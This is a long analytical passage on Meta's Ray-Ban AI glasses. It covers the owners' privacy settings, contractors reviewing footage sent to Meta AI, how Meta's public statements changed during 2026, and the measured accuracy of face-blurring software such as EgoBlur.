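The email also covered camera use, which Meta said was "always enabled" unless the owner turned off "Hey Meta". Camera use had previously been a separate setting, so an owner could talk to the assistant without letting it take pictures. MacRumors described the setting more loosely as now "enabled by default", which sounds as if owners could still turn it off separately.

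### Deleting past interactions

In the email, Meta told owners that they were "still in control" and named deletion as one of the controls they had left. The app keeps a voice activity log under "Glasses privacy", where owners can play back recordings and delete them one at a time or all at once.

Deleting a recording ends Meta's use of it but can't undo a review that has already happened. Each new command creates another recording, so an owner who relied on deletion to avoid review would have to delete constantly, without knowing whether someone had already reviewed the recordings. Meta also lets people download their voice data, but its description of the download doesn't mention any record of whether anyone reviewed the data.

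Pictures taken for questions are in a different part of the app, under "Chats", with the request and the answer, according to Meta's British help page. Sunglass Hut says people can also review and delete the history of their Live AI sessions. Meta promised to stop using deleted voice recordings for improvement, but it made no equally clear promise about deleted pictures.

### Turning off Meta AI

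Turning off "Hey Meta" protected users more than any other single setting. It stopped the glasses from responding to the wake phrase, so they no longer activated by accident when they mistook something else for it. The owner also lost spoken commands such as "take a photo".

Android Central points out that wearers can still start the assistant from the touchpad on the right temple after turning off "Hey Meta". According to the American voice notice, this works only if the owner has assigned the touchpad to Meta AI in the app, so an owner could switch that off too. It is less clear whether a question asked through the touchpad could still make the assistant take a picture. The April email suggests that it could not, but Meta did not explain this.

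By default, wearers can ask a follow-up question without repeating "Hey Meta", according to another Meta help page. The glasses could therefore treat a remark to someone else in the room as a new request. Owners could turn this feature off and keep the rest of the assistant.

With Meta AI off, the glasses still work as a camera and headphones. In michael.team's *How to set up Meta Ray-Ban Glasses with maximum privacy*, an owner describes using them without "Hey Meta" and with the app blocked from using mobile data. Photos still imported automatically. The owner didn't much miss voice capture and disliked the idea of microphones that were always listening. A blind person who bought the glasses to have letters and signs read aloud would lose that feature with the same settings.

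The switch also depended on a working app. In *Cannot turn off “Hey Meta” option gone*, a post on Meta's forum, Maztervader complained that the "Hey Meta" settings page had gone blank on iPhones after an update, and that reinstalling the app had not helped. Anyone affected could not use the main way to refuse while the fault lasted, but one complaint isn't enough to establish how many people had the fault or for how long.

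The following table shows what each control did in February 2026.

| Control | What it stopped | What it left running | Effect on human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing Additional Data | Use of extra usage data for new products and personalisation | Essential Data and everything sent to Meta AI | None for recordings or pictures |
| Cloud processing off | Automatic upload of gallery photos and videos | Questions to Meta AI and Live AI | Kept gallery files off Meta's servers, but not pictures taken for Meta AI |
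| Voice recording storage off | In Europe, storage of recordings for product improvement; Americans no longer had this switch | Processing of speech, transcripts and pictures | Kept Europeans' recordings from reviewers |
| Deleting voice interactions | Later use of those recordings and transcripts | New recordings, and the results of earlier use | Prevented only review that had not yet happened |
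| Camera use off | Pictures taken by Meta AI | Voice questions | Americans had no separate switch after April 2025 |
| "Hey Meta" off | Activation by voice, including by mistake | The touchpad and the capture button | Greatly reduced what could reach a reviewer |
| "Hey Meta" off and touchpad reassigned | New questions to Meta AI from the glasses | The camera, photo import and Essential Data | Closed the route from the assistant to reviewers |

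### Europe and Britain

Users in Europe still had a setting that users in the United States had lost. The European edition of Meta's Supplemental Policy also refers to people who "choose to turn on" Meta AI, while the American edition only describes what happens when people use it.

Refusing storage covered a user's voice recordings but not necessarily the transcripts, which Meta still made in order to answer. In its list of legal grounds, Meta says that it uses recordings and transcripts to improve its voice services "in accordance with your choice", but the only switch it describes for Meta AI is for recordings. A European user could reasonably have thought that turning storage off covered both, and Meta's wording does not make clear whether it did.

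According to Sunglass Hut's answers for shop staff, on 27 May 2026, three months after the newspapers' report, Meta began using Europeans' interactions with Meta AI to improve it. The year may be a mistake, because Meta had begun training its AI on Europeans' public posts and their questions to its assistant on 27 May 2025. If the earlier date is right, Meta could have been using questions asked through European glasses for nine months before the report appeared.

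Meta is more direct in its British edition. In the version in force from 12 October 2026, Meta writes that transcripts of interactions with Meta AI "will be used to improve Meta's products", and presents only the storage of voice recordings as a choice. The sentence also mentions photos and videos that people submit, but it is unclear whether Meta uses those files themselves or only the transcripts of conversations about them. This passage is about virtual reality headsets and took effect more than seven months after the report, so it does not establish what applied to British owners of the glasses in February. It does show that Meta treated a refusal to store voice recordings as covering only the audio.

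### The newspapers' own test

Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten also tried the glasses themselves. They declined to share extra data with Meta during installation, then found that the assistant did not work without an internet connection. They also analysed the app's network traffic and found that the phone was communicating with Meta servers in Sweden and Denmark.

The offline test is good evidence that nobody could use Meta AI without sending data to Meta. Declining to share extra data did not change this, because the phone could not answer the questions itself. The Decoder correctly wrote that users could not turn this processing off.

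The network traffic is harder to interpret. An app allowed to send only Essential Data will still contact Meta's servers to report a weak battery or a failed connection. Apps normally encrypt what they send, so an outside observer can see where the data goes and how much is sent more easily than what it contains. Contact with a server in Denmark therefore doesn't by itself show that a picture went there.

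The location of the server also doesn't show where the data ended up. Meta says in its disclosure for the Meta AI app that its Irish subsidiary shares information and infrastructure with other Meta companies. A recording could pass through a Nordic data centre and later appear on a screen in Nairobi, or it could be deleted without anyone opening it. The reporters could have tested this by asking the assistant about an unmistakable object and then finding an annotator who had seen the picture. Without such a match, the test proves that Meta's computers had to process the reporters' questions, but not that a reviewer received their data.

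### Did people have to opt in before anyone reviewed their data?

Two accounts of the scandal contradict each other. Fortune wrote that workers had access because users had opted into data sharing, whereas UploadVR wrote that Meta AI gave users no way to opt out. If Fortune was right, owners could have prevented that access by declining to share their data.

For American users, the policy supports UploadVR, since Meta tied the opt-in to Additional Data and not to what wearers send to Meta AI.

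Meta's own account of human review also suggests that there was no opt-in. Its spokesperson told Engadget that contractors sometimes review data "when people share content with Meta AI", without mentioning the choice made at setup. Meta had good reason to mention an opt-in if one existed, since that would have been its best answer. The opt-out for visual data that Meta introduced in September 2026 gave users a choice that the earlier settings had not provided.

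Fortune's wording fits one group, Europeans, who had to choose to store their voice recordings before reviewers could work on them. Meta could also have sent annotators only pictures from people who shared Additional Data, even though its policy allowed more. No source reports that it did, and the workers did not describe the settings of the people they saw.

UploadVR's statement also needs a small qualification. Owners could avoid review by turning Meta AI off, as they were told in the April email, but they had no opt-out in the usual sense, a way to keep using the assistant while refusing review.

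### The form for objecting to AI training

Europeans can also use a web form, separate from the glasses' settings, to object to Meta's use of their public posts and their "interactions with AI at Meta features" to develop generative AI. Meta promises to confirm by email that it will stop using this information to develop and improve those models in the future.

On the most natural reading, the form covers the glasses, although it does not mention them. "AI at Meta" includes Meta AI, so a question asked through the glasses is the kind of interaction the form describes, and a picture sent with the question should count as part of it.

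Human review does not appear on the form either. Meta uses labelled pictures to develop its models, so if it honours an objection, it has one less reason to show a picture to an annotator. But the promise concerns generative AI, and does not clearly cover safety checks or speech recognition, which Meta also uses reviewers to improve.

Meta applies an objection to all accounts in the same Accounts Centre, its tool for linking a person's profiles, but requires a new form for any account outside it. Linking the Meta account used for the glasses is optional, so someone who objected through Facebook and kept the glasses account separate would have to object again.

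### What could bystanders refuse?

Only the owner of the glasses or the account holder can make these choices. Other people in a photo or video are warned only by the white light on the frame, which Meta says blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video. Since the second generation, the glasses have disabled the camera when they detect that the light is blocked.

The light comes on both when the wearer takes a photo that stays in the phone's gallery and when Meta AI takes one that a contractor may later see. Bystanders can't tell from the light where the picture is going, and a person who wouldn't mind a photo kept on the phone might well object to one that a contractor could see.

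Whether people notice the light is disputed. Meta says it carefully tested the light's brightness and blink rate. According to the Irish Examiner's *Meta addresses privacy concerns regarding AI Glasses*, Ireland's data protection authority said that nobody had demonstrated comprehensive field testing to confirm that the light works as notice. Brightness tests can show that the light is visible in daylight, but not that people who see it know what it means.

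Bystanders who do understand it can ask the wearer to stop. Meta's older advice for Ray-Ban Stories owners is to stop recording if anyone objects and to turn the glasses off in places such as a doctor's office or a locker room. Under Sunglass Hut's staff sheet, users are responsible for getting consent before they take a photo or video. Both leave the decision to the wearer. If the assistant has already sent a frame to Meta, the bystander can't look it up or delete it.

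The objection form offers bystanders little. It covers a person's own interactions with Meta's AI, and someone who appears in the background when another person asks a question has not interacted with it. Meta also warns on the form that it may still process information about people who object if they appear in pictures others share publicly.

Even if the woman in the bedside-table clip had owned a pair of the glasses and refused everything Meta let her refuse, her choices would not have applied to the pair that filmed her. To stop the recording, she would have had to notice the light and then turn the glasses off or ask the man to do it.

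## How did Meta answer the newspapers and later questions?

From March to September 2026, Meta gave news outlets much the same explanation, that contractors sometimes review what users share with Meta AI. It did not deny that people look at footage from the glasses, but it said less about how the review works and did not answer most of the Swedish newspapers' detailed questions.

### The reply to the newspapers

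The reporters questioned Meta repeatedly before they published. According to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*, they asked where the images that contractors review come from, and whether workers abroad could watch private recordings made in countries such as Sweden. They also asked how Meta informs users, what keeps sensitive material away from annotators, how Meta audits its subcontractors, and how long it stores voice and video recordings.

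Meta took two months to reply. Joyce Omope, a spokesperson in London, then sent a written statement describing how data moves from the glasses to the phone app, and referred the reporters to the Meta AI Terms and the privacy policy. Futurism called the statement terse and quoted a sentence about Live AI, in which Meta says only that "we process that media according to" those two documents.

"Process" could mean that a computer answers the wearer's question, or that an annotator in Nairobi labels the furniture in an image. The quoted sentence mentions Live AI, and a Live AI session left running is the most likely source of the bedside-table clip. But the sentence doesn't confirm that contractors see images from that feature.

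The following table compares the questions, including whether users could object to the review, with Meta's reply and with what it published elsewhere.

| Question | Meta's reply to the newspapers | What Meta published or said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the reviewed images come from? | A description of how data reaches the app, and a reference to Live AI | From March 2026, "content" that people share with Meta AI |
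| Could workers abroad see clips from Sweden? | No direct answer | Nothing specific to Sweden; the policies for the glasses name no country where reviewers work |
| How do users learn about the review? | A reference to the Meta AI Terms and the privacy policy | The same two documents |
| What filters keep sensitive material from annotators? | No direct answer | From March 2026, a statement that Meta filters the data, for example by blurring faces |
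| How does Meta audit its subcontractors? | No direct answer | An assurance from Sama, which Meta passed on, but no description of an audit |
| How long does Meta keep recordings? | No direct answer | Up to a year for voice in the American notice; no period there for pictures |
| Can users object? | No direct answer | A European form about AI training that doesn't mention human review; from September 2026, an opt-out for visual data |

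Some of this silence is understandable, because a company may not want to discuss its supplier contracts, and a detailed account of its filters could show where they fail. It would have been easier for Meta to say how long it keeps users' data. For voice, it could have quoted the limit in its own notice and explained whether that limit applied in Sweden. For pictures, an answer would have given users information missing from the documents about their device.

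The question about Swedish clips was the most important for the newspapers' readers. If Meta kept Europeans' pictures away from annotators, saying so would have greatly weakened the story in Sweden. Its failure to say so doesn't prove that Swedish clips reached Nairobi, since the company avoided nearly every question, including harmless ones.

### The statements of March 2026

When the story spread, Meta began to confirm the practice. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Meta's first statement, which was two sentences long. Meta said that contractors sometimes look at what people share with its assistant, to make the glasses work better, "as stated in our privacy policy". It compared itself with other companies and added, "This data is first filtered to protect people's privacy." Meta also confirmed the practice to the BBC, but answered the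 question about disclosure with only a link.

UploadVR reports that Meta also said the filter blurs number plates as well as faces, and that the light on the frame always comes on when the camera takes images. The point about the light concerns people near the glasses, and didn't help a wearer who wanted to know who would see the picture.

Meta was using a longer version of its statement by 6 March, when Rediff's *Is Your Meta Glass Data Safe?* (2026) reported it in India. Black Enterprise attributes this version to Christopher Sgro, a Meta spokesperson, in its coverage of the lawsuit that two American buyers had filed on 4 March. Sgro first said that the glasses help people use AI "to answer questions about the world around you". He then said that unless users "choose to share media they've captured with Meta or others", it "stays on the user's device", and mentioned the contractors after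 that.

In the longer version, Meta also left out the reference to the privacy policy and made a more cautious promise about filtering. In the first version, Meta said that it filters the data first. Now it said, "We take steps to filter this data", to "help prevent identifying information from being reviewed". A filter that misses one face in ten would break the first promise, on an ordinary reading, but not the second. The lawsuit may explain the more careful wording, although Meta gave no reason for it.

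Meta had not necessarily given up the argument when it dropped the reference to the policy. In *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), an alert published on 9 April, the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg still described disclosure in the terms and policies as Meta's position and expected it to be central to the court case.

The same alert reports the closest Meta came to disputing the workers' accounts. Meta said it had been in contact with Sama, and that Sama was not aware of workflows in which people review sexual or objectionable content, or in which faces remain "consistently unblurred". This denial is narrow enough that it and the workers' accounts could both be true. An annotator assigned to label household objects could come across a naked person without working in a workflow for sexual content, and the workers had complained that the blurring sometimes failed, not that it always did.

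Meta was also repeating what a supplier had told it about the supplier's own conduct, although the newspapers had asked how Meta itself checked. Sama had declined to discuss work for specific clients when the BBC approached it.

In mid-March, during one of his live Instagram sessions, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was asked, "How private are Meta glasses? Who views the content I make?" According to Gizmodo's *Meta to Smart Glasses Owners*, he replied that content leaves the device only if the user has chosen this, "either specifically or generally". He said that photos stay on the device unless the user has turned on cloud storage, that using AI sends data to the server "to get processed", and that Meta informs users each time they cross one of these thresholds.

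Bosworth had been asked who views the content, but for AI features he answered where it goes. As Gizmodo pointed out, he did not mention human reviewers, whose work had caused the scandal when the newspapers reported on it weeks earlier. He may have misjudged what the questioner wanted to know, since many people wonder whether Meta can see their ordinary photos. But the omission matters because he was one of the company's most senior executives, speaking publicly about the product's privacy.

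Later that month, Meta did not respond when Gioino asked for comment.

### From July to September 2026

In July, Meta published a Q&A about the glasses. The first question was who can see a wearer's photos and videos, and Meta answered "You, and only you", except for those the wearer chooses to share. It then listed using Meta AI as one way of sharing, along with sending a photo to friends and posting it on social media. Meta said that anything shared this way "works just like anything else shared there".

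These answers do not mention contractors or any other human reviewers. By then, Meta had been confirming the practice to journalists for four months, so it can't have considered it secret. Meta's own page gave wearers less information about reviewers than news reports had in March.

That month, Meta spokesperson Dina El-Kassaby told Fortune (2026) that the company had built privacy into the glasses "from the ground up" and would strengthen its protections as the glasses became more capable. On 7 August, Engadget published the March explanation again, almost unchanged.

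Meta changed its wording in September, after the plaintiffs in the American lawsuit filed an amended complaint on 31 August. The complaint added people who had never owned the glasses but had been recorded by them. When Hong (2026), in *Feeding the beast*, asked Meta for a response, a spokesperson said the company disagreed with the allegations and would fight them, and added, "If you use Meta AI, we may review that data". Meta still said the purpose was to improve products and people's experiences, and again said that many other companies did the same.

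The September statement was the clearest description so far of when review can happen, because users no longer had to work out whether they had "shared" anything. It didn't specify who does the reviewing. Meta had mentioned contractors since March, but here it wrote only "we", which a reader could take to mean Meta's employees or even its software.

### How well do Meta's claims stand up?

Across the two March versions, Meta made five claims, and they don't all rest on the same evidence.

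The claim that media stays on the user's device is right for ordinary gallery photos if "device" includes the phone and cloud processing is off. But Virtual Reality News, citing the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says that cloud processing is on by default. If so, owners who had never opened the privacy settings would have been sending Meta copies of their photos while the company said that the photos stayed on their devices.

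Meta's help page on cloud media suggests that the feature is off by default, since it describes a confirmation step that would make little sense if the feature were already on. The default could have differed between countries or app versions, so the page doesn't fully settle the question. Meta says it keeps cloud copies out of AI training, so this dispute is more about where files go than about what the annotators saw.

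Meta's second claim, that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, is an admission, and it matches what the workers told the newspapers. But "sometimes" is vague, and Meta has never given a figure for how often this happens.

The claim that other companies do the same is broadly correct. UploadVR gives Amazon, Google and Apple as examples, though these companies differ in the choices they offer users.

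The fourth claim, that the privacy policy discloses the review, is true of the general policy but flattering to Meta, because its American documents about the glasses mentioned reviewers only for voice. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought a close reading of the policy would find nothing that explicitly ruled out the practice, but he was unsure what this meant for Meta's legal liability. When Meta said "as stated", it was claiming that the policy discloses the review, which is more than not ruling it out.

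The last claim, about filtering, is the one that the workers contradicted most directly when they said that faces sometimes remained visible.

### Does asking a question count as sharing?

Meta's answer depends heavily on the word "share", which the company had used in this way since its 2024 statement to TechCrunch. TweakTown's *Meta confirms new Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses can harvest what wearers see* notes that Meta had earlier told TechCrunch it did not train on photos and videos unless users submitted them to AI.

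Nobody would object to calling it sharing when a wearer picks a photo from the gallery and sends it to Meta AI, because the wearer has seen the photo and decided to send it.

Asking about something in view is a less obvious case. Someone who looks at a sign and asks what it says knows that the camera has to take a picture, and most people would guess that the picture goes to Meta, so it is fair to call this a choice to send something to the company. But the March statement refers to media that users have "captured" and then "choose to share", which implies two steps. Asking a question is a single step, and the wearer never sees the picture. A wearer who lets a computer read the sign also may not want a stranger to look at the rest of the room.

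With Live AI, the wearer chooses to start the session but doesn't choose each image that follows, so that first choice means less the longer the session runs.

If conversation accidentally triggers the glasses to take a picture, the picture leaves the device without the wearer choosing to share it in any normal sense, and Meta's statement is false in that case. UploadVR believes that such misactivations explain some of the intimate images the workers saw. Nobody has published figures on how many reviewed pictures began this way, so it is unclear how many of them the statement is wrong about.

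Meta had already acknowledged in its American voice notice that the glasses can record sound after a false wake, when the user didn't mean to activate the assistant. Those recordings leave the device too, so Bosworth's claim that users have chosen this "every time" conflicts with his own company's notice, unless "generally" was meant to allow for exceptions.

He seems to have meant that people who turn on the assistant accept whatever comes with it, including the occasional mistake. This is partly right, since anyone who buys a voice assistant knows that it mishears things. But Meta had made that general choice much harder to refuse in April 2025, when it removed American owners' separate setting for camera use. Such a broad choice shows that owners wanted the assistant, but not that they wanted any particular picture to leave the glasses.

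Bosworth also said that Meta informs users when their data is about to go to the server. This is accurate for cloud processing, but Engadget wrote that Meta "doesn't exactly make this clear" when people use the AI features. Gizmodo made a similar complaint about information that Meta gives only in its terms of service. Gizmodo went too far, however, when it wrote that anything captured with a "Hey Meta" command goes to the servers and is open to review. Meta says it doesn't train AI on gallery photos taken this way.

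"Share" has another meaning in the Meta AI app, where Meta asks owners whether to share Additional Data. An owner who had declined could have read the March statement and wrongly concluded that contractors would never see anything. The mistake would have been reasonable, because Meta used "share" both for something owners could refuse and for something that happened whenever they asked about what they saw.

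The word doesn't fit people in front of the camera, such as the woman in the bedside-table clip, who shared nothing with anyone. The amended complaint makes this argument for bystanders in general, who may notice the glasses and even agree to a recording without knowing that people overseas could inspect it. Meta's September wording, "If you use Meta AI", is better for wearers but also leaves out bystanders.

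### The case for Meta

Meta has a stronger case for human review than it made in its short statements. An assistant that describes the world will make mistakes, and software can't reliably find all of its own. If the assistant misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, a person who compares the picture with the answer can catch the error, and the correction can help later users. Meta could fairly argue that the assistant would be less safe without this review, especially for blind people, who rely on it most and may have no easy way to check its answers.

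The company had also told users in its terms, before the newspapers started asking, that people may review their interactions with AI. Its competitors had used human reviewers for years. Meta acknowledged the practice within days of the story breaking and did not blame a rogue supplier.

These are good reasons to have people review some pictures, but weaker reasons to review the pictures of users who would rather say no. Meta could have asked for volunteers or let users refuse. Either would have given it fewer and perhaps less varied examples, which is a real drawback, but Meta did not argue in its March statements that the drawback was too great. It said that review improves the product and that others do it too. Neither point explains why American users could not refuse human review and still use the assistant.

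The argument about disclosure has a similar limit. Barnes & Thornburg observe that a company can believe it has said enough while a customer reasonably believes the product is private. This seems true of pictures from the glasses.

### What Meta wanted shop staff to say

The Swedish reporters visited ten eyewear stores to find out what staff knew about privacy. According to Help Net Security, employees gave contradictory answers, and many believed that all data stays locally in the app. Some did not know whether the glasses automatically shared anything with Meta. A buyer who relied on those answers could have misunderstood how the glasses work, though the reporters don't seem to have found a deliberate attempt to mislead customers.

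A four-page sheet hosted by the eyewear chain Sunglass Hut gives staff better answers. Its answer to the question about moderators and private moments is nearly the same text that Sgro gave the press in March, including the admission about contractors. An employee who read it out would tell the customer something true and important that several of the Swedish shop assistants had not known.

The sheet also advises staff to "acknowledge customer concern honestly" and then, as customers become more confident, to shift "the focus to photo privacy and the bystander LED", the light on the frame. It lists three safeguards to mention: photos and videos stay on the device, the light shows when the wearer takes one, and the camera won't record if something covers the light.

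None of the three safeguards covers what happens to a picture after it reaches Meta AI, though the instruction to be honest comes first and there is nothing sinister about training salespeople to reassure customers. A customer who has read about Nairobi and asks whether strangers can watch their footage would hear a correct answer about contractors, then reassurance about a different set of pictures and a light meant to alert other people. The customer might well leave feeling that the worry had been dealt with.

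The sheet names no author. Meta probably wrote the answers, or at least supplied them, because they refer to "our AI glasses" and "our Community Standards" and use "we" for the company that employs the contractors. They refer to EssilorLuxottica, which owns Sunglass Hut, in the third person and sometimes shorten its name to "EL". The abbreviation is weak evidence that someone edited the text for use within the eyewear group.

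The sheet has no date either. Sunglass Hut keeps it in a 2026 folder, and it says AI training in the European Union began on "May 27th, 2026". If that year is correct, the sheet was written around the end of May 2026 or later, because it describes the training as already under way. If the year is a mistake for 2025, the sheet's close match with the March statement still suggests it was written in 2026, though Meta could have had the wording ready before the newspapers published.

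Meta's public answers in July took much the same approach as the sheet. They began with the privacy of photos, and five of the seven questions were about the light, including why it is white and what happens when people try to cover it.

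## Did Meta's filtering keep private material from reviewers?

Meta's filtering did not keep all private material from reviewers. According to the best-supported account, software automatically blurred faces but missed some. Even blurring every face would have left naked bodies, bedrooms and bank cards visible, and Meta has not publicly mentioned removing such scenes before reviewers see them.

### What "filtered" could mean

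Meta said in March 2026 that it filters data before review, which could mean several things. Software might discard sensitive clips so that annotators never receive them, or blur faces and pass on the rest. Meta might also remove the account details that link a file to its owner, or alter a speaker's voice. Of these measures, only discarding a clip keeps all of its contents from annotators, while the others make it harder to identify the people involved.

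Meta has confirmed that it blurs faces and number plates in images. It gave the BBC face blurring as one example of its filtering, according to *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026). The pitch change described in Meta's voice notice applies to what wearers say to the assistant. It is unclear whether Meta also alters the voices in videos shared with Meta AI.

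Meta has been vaguer about account details. In September it told Hong that it takes steps "to help remove identifying information". According to The News International, a Meta help page describes a similar step before the company uses visual data to improve its products. Identifying information probably includes the name on an account, but it also includes faces, so both statements could refer only to the blurring.

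Discarding sensitive clips would have mattered most to the people in them. Former Meta employees in the United States told the Swedish reporters that Meta was not supposed to train AI on sensitive data, according to The Decoder. That describes a rule, but not how Meta enforced it. If software filtered the clips, it let through the scenes that the annotators described. If Meta relied on annotators to reject clips, they had to watch each one first. The Next Web writes, without giving a source, that the workers could not even flag footage they thought was filmed without consent.

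### Did Meta blur the footage at all?

The former employees said that software automatically blurs faces in the material for annotators but can miss them in difficult light. This matches the annotators' complaint that faces were visible.

Some later reports go further. The Next Web wrote that the footage "was not anonymised before review", and *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) called it "unredacted".

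The evidence favours the view that the blurring existed but sometimes failed. The former employees and the annotators worked for different companies, at opposite ends of the same process, and their accounts agree. The annotators are unlikely to have complained that the blurring was unreliable if they had never seen a blurred face. Sama's narrow denial, that it knew of no work in which faces stayed "consistently unblurred", also fits with occasional failures.

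The Next Web cites nobody for its stronger claim, and Komando's claim is a single line in a consumer advice article published more than eight months after the investigation. Both may have used the words loosely. A picture of a naked person with a blurred face is hardly redacted in the ordinary sense, and a bank card in the same picture could still reveal the person's name.

How often the blurring failed is much less certain. *Eyes Wide Open?*, a briefing on smart glasses by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the failures as frequent, while reports closer to the investigation say only that they happened sometimes. The American lawsuit against Meta also alleges that workers saw identifiable faces, but the original complaint relied on the Swedish report, so it is not independent confirmation. Hong notes that nobody has proven the allegations in court.

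### How blurring software works and why it misses faces

Nobody has shown which system Meta used on images from the Ray-Ban glasses, but Meta has published a system for similar footage. *EgoBlur* (Raina, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) describes software that Meta developed for Project Aria, a research project in which people record their surroundings with camera glasses.

EgoBlur first uses a detector, a model trained on many example pictures, to draw a rectangle around anything in each frame that it identifies as a face. It then applies a Gaussian blur, which smears the features by replacing each pixel inside the rectangle with a weighted average of the pixels around it.

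If the detector misses a face, the software doesn't blur it. How many faces it misses depends partly on the confidence threshold, which the operator sets. The detector scores each possible face, and the software blurs only those that reach the threshold. A high threshold leaves doubtful faces unblurred, while a low one also blurs objects that aren't faces, such as lamps and door handles. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026), which compares several systems on footage from cars, found that EgoBlur missed many objects at its default threshold of 0.9, and therefore also tested it at 0.5.

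*RoboCap-10k* (Hughes, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in blurring faces across 10,000 hours of video from cameras on workers' hats. The researchers accepted one false alarm in every twenty frames, and their detector found 77.3% of the faces in a test. Accepting four times as many false alarms would have raised that to 87.7%, but they decided against it because mistaken blurs often cover the hands and objects that the video is supposed to show. Meta had a similar reason to limit false alarms, since an annotator can't label an object under a blur, but it has not published the setting it uses.

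Footage from head-worn cameras is difficult for ordinary detectors, which are usually trained on photographs taken at eye level. Hughes and colleagues found that faces in their footage were often small, seen from above, distorted near the edge of the lens, partly hidden by a hand, or blurred by the wearer's head movements. Some of these problems are specific to a hat with very wide lenses, but people who wear glasses also turn their heads, hold things up in front of them, and stand in front of mirrors, which can bring their own faces into the picture.

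Software can cover some missed faces by using detections of the same face in earlier or later frames. *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person video of emergency medical work, adds this kind of tracking after EgoBlur because EgoBlur may miss faces that are side-on or partly hidden. Tracking could help with video and with the stream of images from Live AI, but it can't help with the single still that the glasses take to answer a question, because there are no neighbouring frames.

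### How many faces do detectors find?

Researchers measure a detector's recall, the share of faces in a set of pictures that it finds. Raina and colleagues tested EgoBlur on Casual Conversations, a set of videos Meta uses to compare how well AI works for different groups of people, and on 23,242 faces in footage from Aria glasses. They also tested RetinaFace, a detector from academic research. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024), which describes a collection of more than 200 hours of video from head-worn cameras, reports how well RetinaFace worked on those recordings. Hughes and colleagues tested RetinaFace and their own detector on the same 1,336 faces.

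| Footage | Who tested it | RetinaFace | Detector meant for head-worn cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations videos | Raina and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.8% (EgoBlur) |
| Aria glasses, colour | Raina and colleagues | 90.5% | 93.8% (EgoBlur) |
| Aria glasses, greyscale | Raina and colleagues | 82.5% | 89.9% (EgoBlur) |
| Head-worn video, typical frames | *The Visual Experience Dataset* | Over 99% | Not tested |
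| Head-worn video, most difficult sessions | *The Visual Experience Dataset* | Over 87% | Not tested |
| Hat cameras at workplaces | Hughes and colleagues | 25.1% | 77.3% (their own) |

RetinaFace found nearly every face in one collection and a quarter of those in another. The tests used different settings and different rules for how closely a rectangle had to match a face to count, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a high score on one camera's footage does not guarantee a high score on another's. The hat cameras are an extreme case, and the Aria glasses are a closer match for the Ray-Bans because people wear both on the face.

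EgoBlur also performed below its averages on the hardest pictures. In the colour footage from Aria glasses, it found 85.4% of faces in scenes that were too dark, which fits the former employee's remark about light. It found 89.2% of faces with something in front of them, but only 43.0% of those cut off by the edge of the picture. Someone lying or standing very close to the wearer is often only partly in the frame, so the software could easily miss faces in intimate scenes, although a cut-off face also reveals less.

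Meta has since released a second version of EgoBlur. Meta offers it on its *EgoBlur* page for Aria and other head-mounted cameras, but says it has measured its accuracy only on Aria data, and gives no figures. It also advises people to use the version that matches their device. Anyone relying on EgoBlur for the Ray-Ban glasses would therefore need to test it on pictures from those glasses first.

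Processing time was probably not the obstacle. By Meta's figures, the new face detector takes about 21 milliseconds to check a two-megapixel picture on a graphics processor, so one processor could check a million in under six hours.

### A hypothetical million images

Meta has not published its face detector's accuracy, so the following figures are only illustrative. If Meta sent annotators a million images with one face in each, a detector that found 99% of faces would leave 10,000 visible. One that found 93.8%, as EgoBlur did on colour footage from Aria glasses, would leave 62,000.

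One face per image is probably too high an estimate. According to Meta's *EgoBlur* documentation, the 160,000 Aria images used to train the newer face detector contained about 24,000 marked faces, or 15 per 100 images. If the Ray-Ban images had the same proportion, a million of them would contain 150,000 faces, and a detector that finds 99% of faces would leave 1,500 visible. This is only a rough guide, because Meta may not have chosen its training images to match everyday use.

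In the original example, an annotator who labels 1,000 images a day would see about ten uncovered faces every day. The annotator could truthfully say that the blurring sometimes fails, even if Meta's engineers were right that it works 99% of the time. The workers' accounts therefore establish that the filter missed faces, but not whether it was very good or mediocre.

### What a perfect face blur would leave in view

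EgoBlur detects only faces and number plates. If it had worked perfectly on the clip from the bedside table, it would have hidden the woman's face, but the annotator would still have watched her undress. It would also leave bank card numbers and addresses on letters readable, and someone who knew the bedroom might recognise whose it was. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of research on first-person video, describes work on whether such video can reveal biometric traits without its makers intending it to.

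To keep nudity from reviewers, software would have to judge the whole scene. The survey mentions a 2019 system by Steil and colleagues that shuts off the video when it detects sensitive content and uses the wearer's eye movements to decide when to restart it. Meta could run a similar check on its servers and discard doubtful images before annotators receive them. The check would miss some scenes, but Meta could make it very cautious, because each mistaken rejection would remove only one training image out of a great many. Mistaken blurring is more of a problem because annotators still have to label the spoiled image.

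Documents are harder to protect. When a blind user asks the assistant to read a letter, a reviewer can't check the answer if the text is blurred. The survey describes an approach from research on what people eat, where software turns each picture into a written description so that nobody needs to store the picture. That doesn't help a reviewer who has to check whether the software described the picture correctly. For this kind of request, Meta would have to leave the image out of the review or ask the user first.

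### What Meta would need to publish

Meta could produce the most useful figures by randomly sampling the images it sent to annotators after filtering and counting how many still showed a recognisable face, a naked person or a readable private document. The sample need not be enormous. If one image in a thousand showed a naked person, a sample of 10,000 would be expected to contain about ten.

Meta would need to give separate results for single questions, Live AI and videos users shared, and for images taken in poor light, because a good average could hide a bad result in bedrooms at night. It would also have to say how many images human reviewers saw, since even a tiny failure rate can affect many people if the total is large. If Meta does remove sensitive clips before review, it should say what share of them it catches.

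The figures would have to cover the months before the newspapers published, because the annotators were describing what they saw before February 2026 and Meta could have improved the filter since. A test of the current filter would still be useful to people who wear the glasses now.

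## Do other companies review such data, and do they say so?

Amazon, Google, Apple and OpenAI all acknowledge that people review what users send to their assistants, so Meta was partly right when it told Hong in September 2026 that its review "works the same way as many other companies". But the other companies explain human review more plainly than Meta did for pictures, and most of them let users refuse more of it without giving up the assistant.

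### The voice assistant cases of 2019

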